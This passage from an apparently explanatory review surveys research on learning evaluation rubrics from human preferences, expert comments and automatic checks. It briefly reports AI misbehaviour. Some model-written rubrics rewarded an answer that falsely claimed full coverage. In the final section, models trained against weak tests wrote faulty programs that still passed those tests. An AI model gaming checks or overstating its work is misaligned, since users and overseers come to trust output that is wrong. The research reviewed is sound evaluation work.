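The web criteria were the least obvious and also the least useful, though they still scored a good 2.46 out of 3 for usefulness. Some required things the models couldn't produce, such as charts. They work better as a supplement to a language model's criteria than as a replacement. They covered 50% of the criteria that people had written or approved for three of the datasets, compared with 62% for 30 criteria from a language model. The two lists together covered 74%. Doubling the language model's list to 60 criteria raised its coverage to 69%, about five points less than adding the web criteria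 did.

Claude's drafts met only half of the web criteria on average, so drafts do fall short in ways that a request doesn't mention. The average doesn't show whether a user's choices between drafts would reveal these shortcomings, because it would be the same whether half the drafts met each criterion or every draft missed the same half of the criteria. Web advice names a standard but doesn't show whether this user cares about it.

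The two sources could be combined. When Wadhwa and colleagues had Claude revise its drafts to meet the web criteria, the share of criteria met rose from 51% to 90%. A developer could show people a draft before and after such a revision, so that the two versions differ in the missing quality, and ask which they prefer.

### Standards that belong to specialists

Most extraction methods depend on a language model to put the criteria into words, so a specialist's standard can get lost even when a specialist made the choices. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) measured how well language models come up with the criteria that people would use. Its 1,147 pairs of answers have human preference labels and favour hard cases, such as those where the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. For each prompt, two annotators wrote yes-or-no criteria without seeing the answers, and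 a senior reviewer merged their lists. Most rubrics had four to six items.

The same judges then compared the answers with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, and with the human one:

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
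| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Judges scored 22 to 28 points higher with human rubrics than with rubrics they wrote themselves. Writing more rubrics didn't help GPT-4o-mini, which scored 48.0% with four and 46.8% with 32. But another judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 75.4% with just two randomly chosen human criteria, up from 58.0% with its own full rubric.

In one prompt, a user asked for code that converts any SQL database query into a MongoDB query, "to handle all the cases". That isn't realistic, and the human rubric required the answer to admit it. The model-written rubric instead required particular software libraries that the user hadn't requested. It rejected the honest answer and accepted one that falsely claimed to cover every case. Another user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years without giving an interest rate. People preferred the answer that asked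 for the rate, but the model's rubric favoured the one that assumed 3%.

Zhang and colleagues found that five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria. They also report that 54% to 76% of the generated criteria matched no human criterion, and call these hallucinations. That label is too harsh, because a list of 15 criteria that covered all five human ones once each would still leave 10 of them, or 67%, unmatched, and some of the extra criteria may be sound. *Rubricon* (2026) avoids this problem by scoring the same answers with generated and expert-written rubrics and comparing the rankings.

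The models in RubricBench wrote their rubrics from the prompt alone, so the gap doesn't measure how well a method can learn criteria from choices. Seeing that people preferred the honest answer about MongoDB might have given the models enough of a hint. Some of the missing criteria also needed no special expertise, as the question about savings shows. Even with the human rubrics, about 15% of the verdicts were wrong. In one case, the rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code, and the judge noted that answer B failed this requirement but still chose it for its better explanation.

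Two studies give clearer examples of specialist standards. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals, and an AI system predicted where two experts would disagree. One reviewer had complained that a medical test gave too many false alarms to be useful in the clinic. The AI system predicted that the experts would split over this complaint because the paper's limited scope might excuse the problem, but both experts accepted the complaint. The study found that experts often agree in such cases because they share standards of their field that the AI system lacks. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), one expert caught an answer that treated two mutually exclusive states as compatible, an error that a lay annotator would probably have missed.

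### Six criteria and seven physicists' choices

Specialists may also agree on the criteria but choose differently. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, studied which research proposals appeal to which researchers. They fixed six criteria in advance: generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. Most of what is learned is how to assess each criterion.

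A language model first rates old proposals using later results, citations and reviews. A second rubric is meant to produce similar ratings from what was known when the proposal was written. Where the ratings differ, another model revises the second rubric's wording. For example, if a proposal earned a high novelty rating just by claiming to be new, the revised rubric may require more evidence of novelty. With GPT-5.5, these revisions reduced the average error from 0.216 to 0.183 on the rating scale.

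A preference between two proposals then depends on

$$U = \sum_{k=1}^{6} w_k x_k + \sum_{r} \alpha_r \phi_r$$

where $x_k$ is the first proposal's lead on criterion $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight on that criterion. Each $\phi_r$ records whether a special rule applies to one proposal and not the other, and $\alpha_r$ is the weight on that rule. A positive $U$ favours the first proposal. Suppose it leads by 1 on novelty, with a weight of 0.3, and trails by 1 on generality, with a weight of 0.5. Then $U$ is −0.2, and the second proposal wins. If a researcher makes an exception for new ideas that come with a cheap test, and this rule adds 0.4, the first proposal wins instead.

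Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each made 15 comparisons for training and 10 for testing. The accuracy measure gives more weight to confident choices and counts a prediction only if it is right whichever order the proposals are in. The method scored 0.693, compared with 0.642 for the best alternative and 0.479 for GPT-5.5 with the 15 comparisons in its prompt.

Most of that score came from the general weights and rules, which Fan and colleagues had learned from the verdicts of a panel of language models, rather than from the researchers' own choices. The general version already scored 0.680. Adjusting the six weights to each person left the score at 0.679, and adding personal rules raised it to 0.693, a gain over the general version of about one pair out of the 70 tested. Two of the researchers made opposite choices on the same proposals, so their preferences did differ, but 15 comparisons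 were too few to capture much of the variation between people. The fixed list of six criteria also leaves out some preferences, such as a physicist's preference for projects that suit the laboratory's equipment.

### Details that an overall verdict hides

A supervisor reading a thesis proposal might object that the student will never find 50 doctors and 50 teachers to interview. If the supervisor only chooses between two proposals, that objection goes unrecorded, and the supervisor may even choose the proposal with the unrealistic plan. A comment in the margin shows both the objection and the sentence that prompted it.

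Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, a study led by the company Sakana AI, learn rubrics from such comments. A language model reads the comments on a set of documents and writes a first rubric. Each criterion says when to comment, what concern to raise and how specifically, and how the criterion differs from similar ones, and it includes a few real examples. The method then improves the rubric over ten rounds:

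1. Predict: a model reads a document, a marked passage and the rubric, writes the comment it expects from the expert, and lists the criteria it used.
2. Score: a judge compares this with the expert's actual comment, and gives 0 to 10 points for raising the same concern at the same level of detail.
3. Revise: another model sees each prediction with its score and the criteria behind it, and then adds, splits, merges or rewrites criteria.

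The final rubric is the one that best predicts comments on a separate set of documents, and the test uses documents not used in either step. Keeping each prediction together with its criteria helped a little. The full method scored 4.93 on average, compared with 4.78 when comments, scores and criteria were in separate lists.

| Task | Comments | No rubric | First rubric | Refined rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
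| Research proposals | real | 3.00 | 3.21 | 3.42 |
| Essays | real | 7.98 | 8.54 | 8.71 |
| Medical chat | synthetic | 6.62 | 6.72 | 7.31 |
| Biology | synthetic | 0.56 | 2.66 | 2.75 |
| Chemistry | synthetic | 1.76 | 3.42 | 3.73 |
| Cybersecurity | synthetic | 1.18 | 7.13 | 7.43 |
| Education | synthetic | 1.37 | 3.96 | 3.95 |
| Health | synthetic | 1.82 | 3.84 | 4.75 |
| Materials science | synthetic | 1.79 | 2.43 | 2.31 |
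| Average | | 2.90 | 4.66 | 4.93 |

Most of the improvement came from the first rubric, and most of it was on tasks with synthetic comments. A language model wrote the comments for these seven tasks from an existing rubric, so there was a definite rubric to find. The average gain was 2.4 points on these tasks and 0.6 on the two tasks with real comments.

The evidence is thin for research proposals, the task closest to the expert judgment that the method is meant for. One reviewer wrote all the comments, and the data covered only 12 proposals, three of them used for testing. The gain of 0.42 points was smaller than the standard deviation of scores without a rubric, which was 0.57 over five runs. Those runs all used the same three test proposals, so a different three could change the result further. The reviewer's standards may also have drifted between the first proposal and the last.

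Some comments may not follow from any general rule. One proposal listed the need for large datasets and computing power as a limitation. The reviewer replied that training needs these resources but deployment doesn't, which could even be an advantage. The predicted comment remarked on the resource limits without making this point, and scored 3. A rubric line about "unclear limitations" would not have produced the reviewer's reply, which depended on knowing how such models work.

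The refined rubric for proposals is still useful to read. It grew from five criteria to nine, with new ones for misplaced content and for literature reviews that list papers without comparing them. The methods criterion now mentions feasibility, so it would cover the 50 doctors. The rubric also has a criterion for praise, which one built only from complaints would lack.

In the six scientific and technical domains, from biology to materials science, Yoshida and colleagues could compare the learned rubric with the one used to generate the synthetic comments. Refinement raised coverage of the original criteria from 8.1 to 9.2 out of 10 but lowered precision from 8.0 to 7.8. Weak documents met 4.3 more of the original criteria after a model revised them with the refined rubric, and 3.4 more after it revised them without a rubric. On education documents, however, the model did slightly better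 without one.

One limitation is that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the rubrics, predicted the comments and judged the predictions, though DeepSeek and GPT models also predicted comments better with a rubric. A bigger limitation is that the method is always given the passage to comment on, so the scores don't measure an expert's skill in noticing that a sentence needs a comment. The study also doesn't compare comments with overall verdicts from the same experts, so it can't show how much information the verdicts would have left out.

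### Can expert annotators solve the problem?

Hiring experts can help when a task requires specialist standards, but their overall verdicts don't show how they judged local details. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 people with at least a master's degree compared long research reports. At least three of them judged each pair, and the majority decided, which should reduce careless errors. However, each expert gave only an overall verdict on each pair.

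Experts also disagree a lot. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), 50 people with graduate degrees and a background in computing judged ten pairs of AI-written research reports. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If they all shared one standard and made independent mistakes, each would be right about 70% of the time, because $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$. A majority of three such experts would be right about 78% of the time. If they held different standards, adding more experts would make the majority steadier but would not show what each standard was.

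Expertise is also narrow. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts reviewed 151 points from 20 reports where they had disagreed with a language model. They could keep their own judgment or switch to the model's, and they switched more often when the topic was further from their specialty. A degree in the right field may not be enough to judge an answer to a question about one particular method.

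### AI help for annotators

An AI assistant could help annotators find flaws, but annotators may also adopt its mistakes. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from a chatbot's answers, which raters marked as accurate or inaccurate. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, majority votes 80.6%, and an AI fact-checker with a search engine 87.7%.

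The fact-checker was much less reliable on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. It got 60.5% of these right, while the raters' majority vote got 71.3%. Handing only those sentences to the raters raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and showing them the fact-checker's search results and quotations raised it to 91.3%. When raters also saw the fact-checker's verdict and confidence, they relied on it too much. The benefit of showing evidence disappeared as raters gained practice.

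In a larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found that help can backfire. They collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or a model was lying. Majority votes of three people were right 62.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. The votes and Claude made different mistakes, so choosing the correct answer whenever they disagreed would have raised accuracy to 78.0%.

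One kind of help showed people three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason. In another, Gemini split the task into smaller questions and answered most of them. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7% and 64.5%. But on items that the model helping them got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with Sonnet's three answers and from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini's smaller questions. People seldom picked the right answer when it was among Sonnet's three but wasn't its first choice.

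Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't prove the help caused the change. Still, the contrast with the fact-checking study is plausible. Jain and colleagues got their best result by showing evidence instead of answers, and only where the AI system was unsure. When people make choices with an assistant's answers in view, those choices may partly reflect the assistant's standards. A rubric extracted from them would then present a language model's criteria as people's own.

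Noticing an error also doesn't guarantee a corrected label. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They caught 44% of the planted errors. They revised their own ratings in 21% of the cases with a planted error and in 17% of the cases where the AI judge had been right.

### Criteria that tools can check

A program can check some criteria without a human judge, by counting characters, running code or testing whether the buttons on a good-looking web page work. Wen and colleagues provide some evidence that this helps. When they trained models on correctness instead of predicted human approval, the models gave more correct answers, and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

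But a weak check can do harm. In their main experiment, the reward for programs came from an automatic check that ran only the two simplest tests for each problem. The team chose this check to imitate people, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, whereas a full set averaged 34. Models trained on the two simple tests produced faulty programs that also passed the tests people wrote.

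Tools complement the statistical methods well because they are best at the questions with objective answers that Movva and colleagues set aside. They are little help in judging an offer of coffee, or whether a research question is worth asking. They also check only what someone has thought to specify. A program could easily test whether a sales analysis adjusts for the season, but most of the business users who reviewed an analysis without that adjustment didn't notice it was missing.
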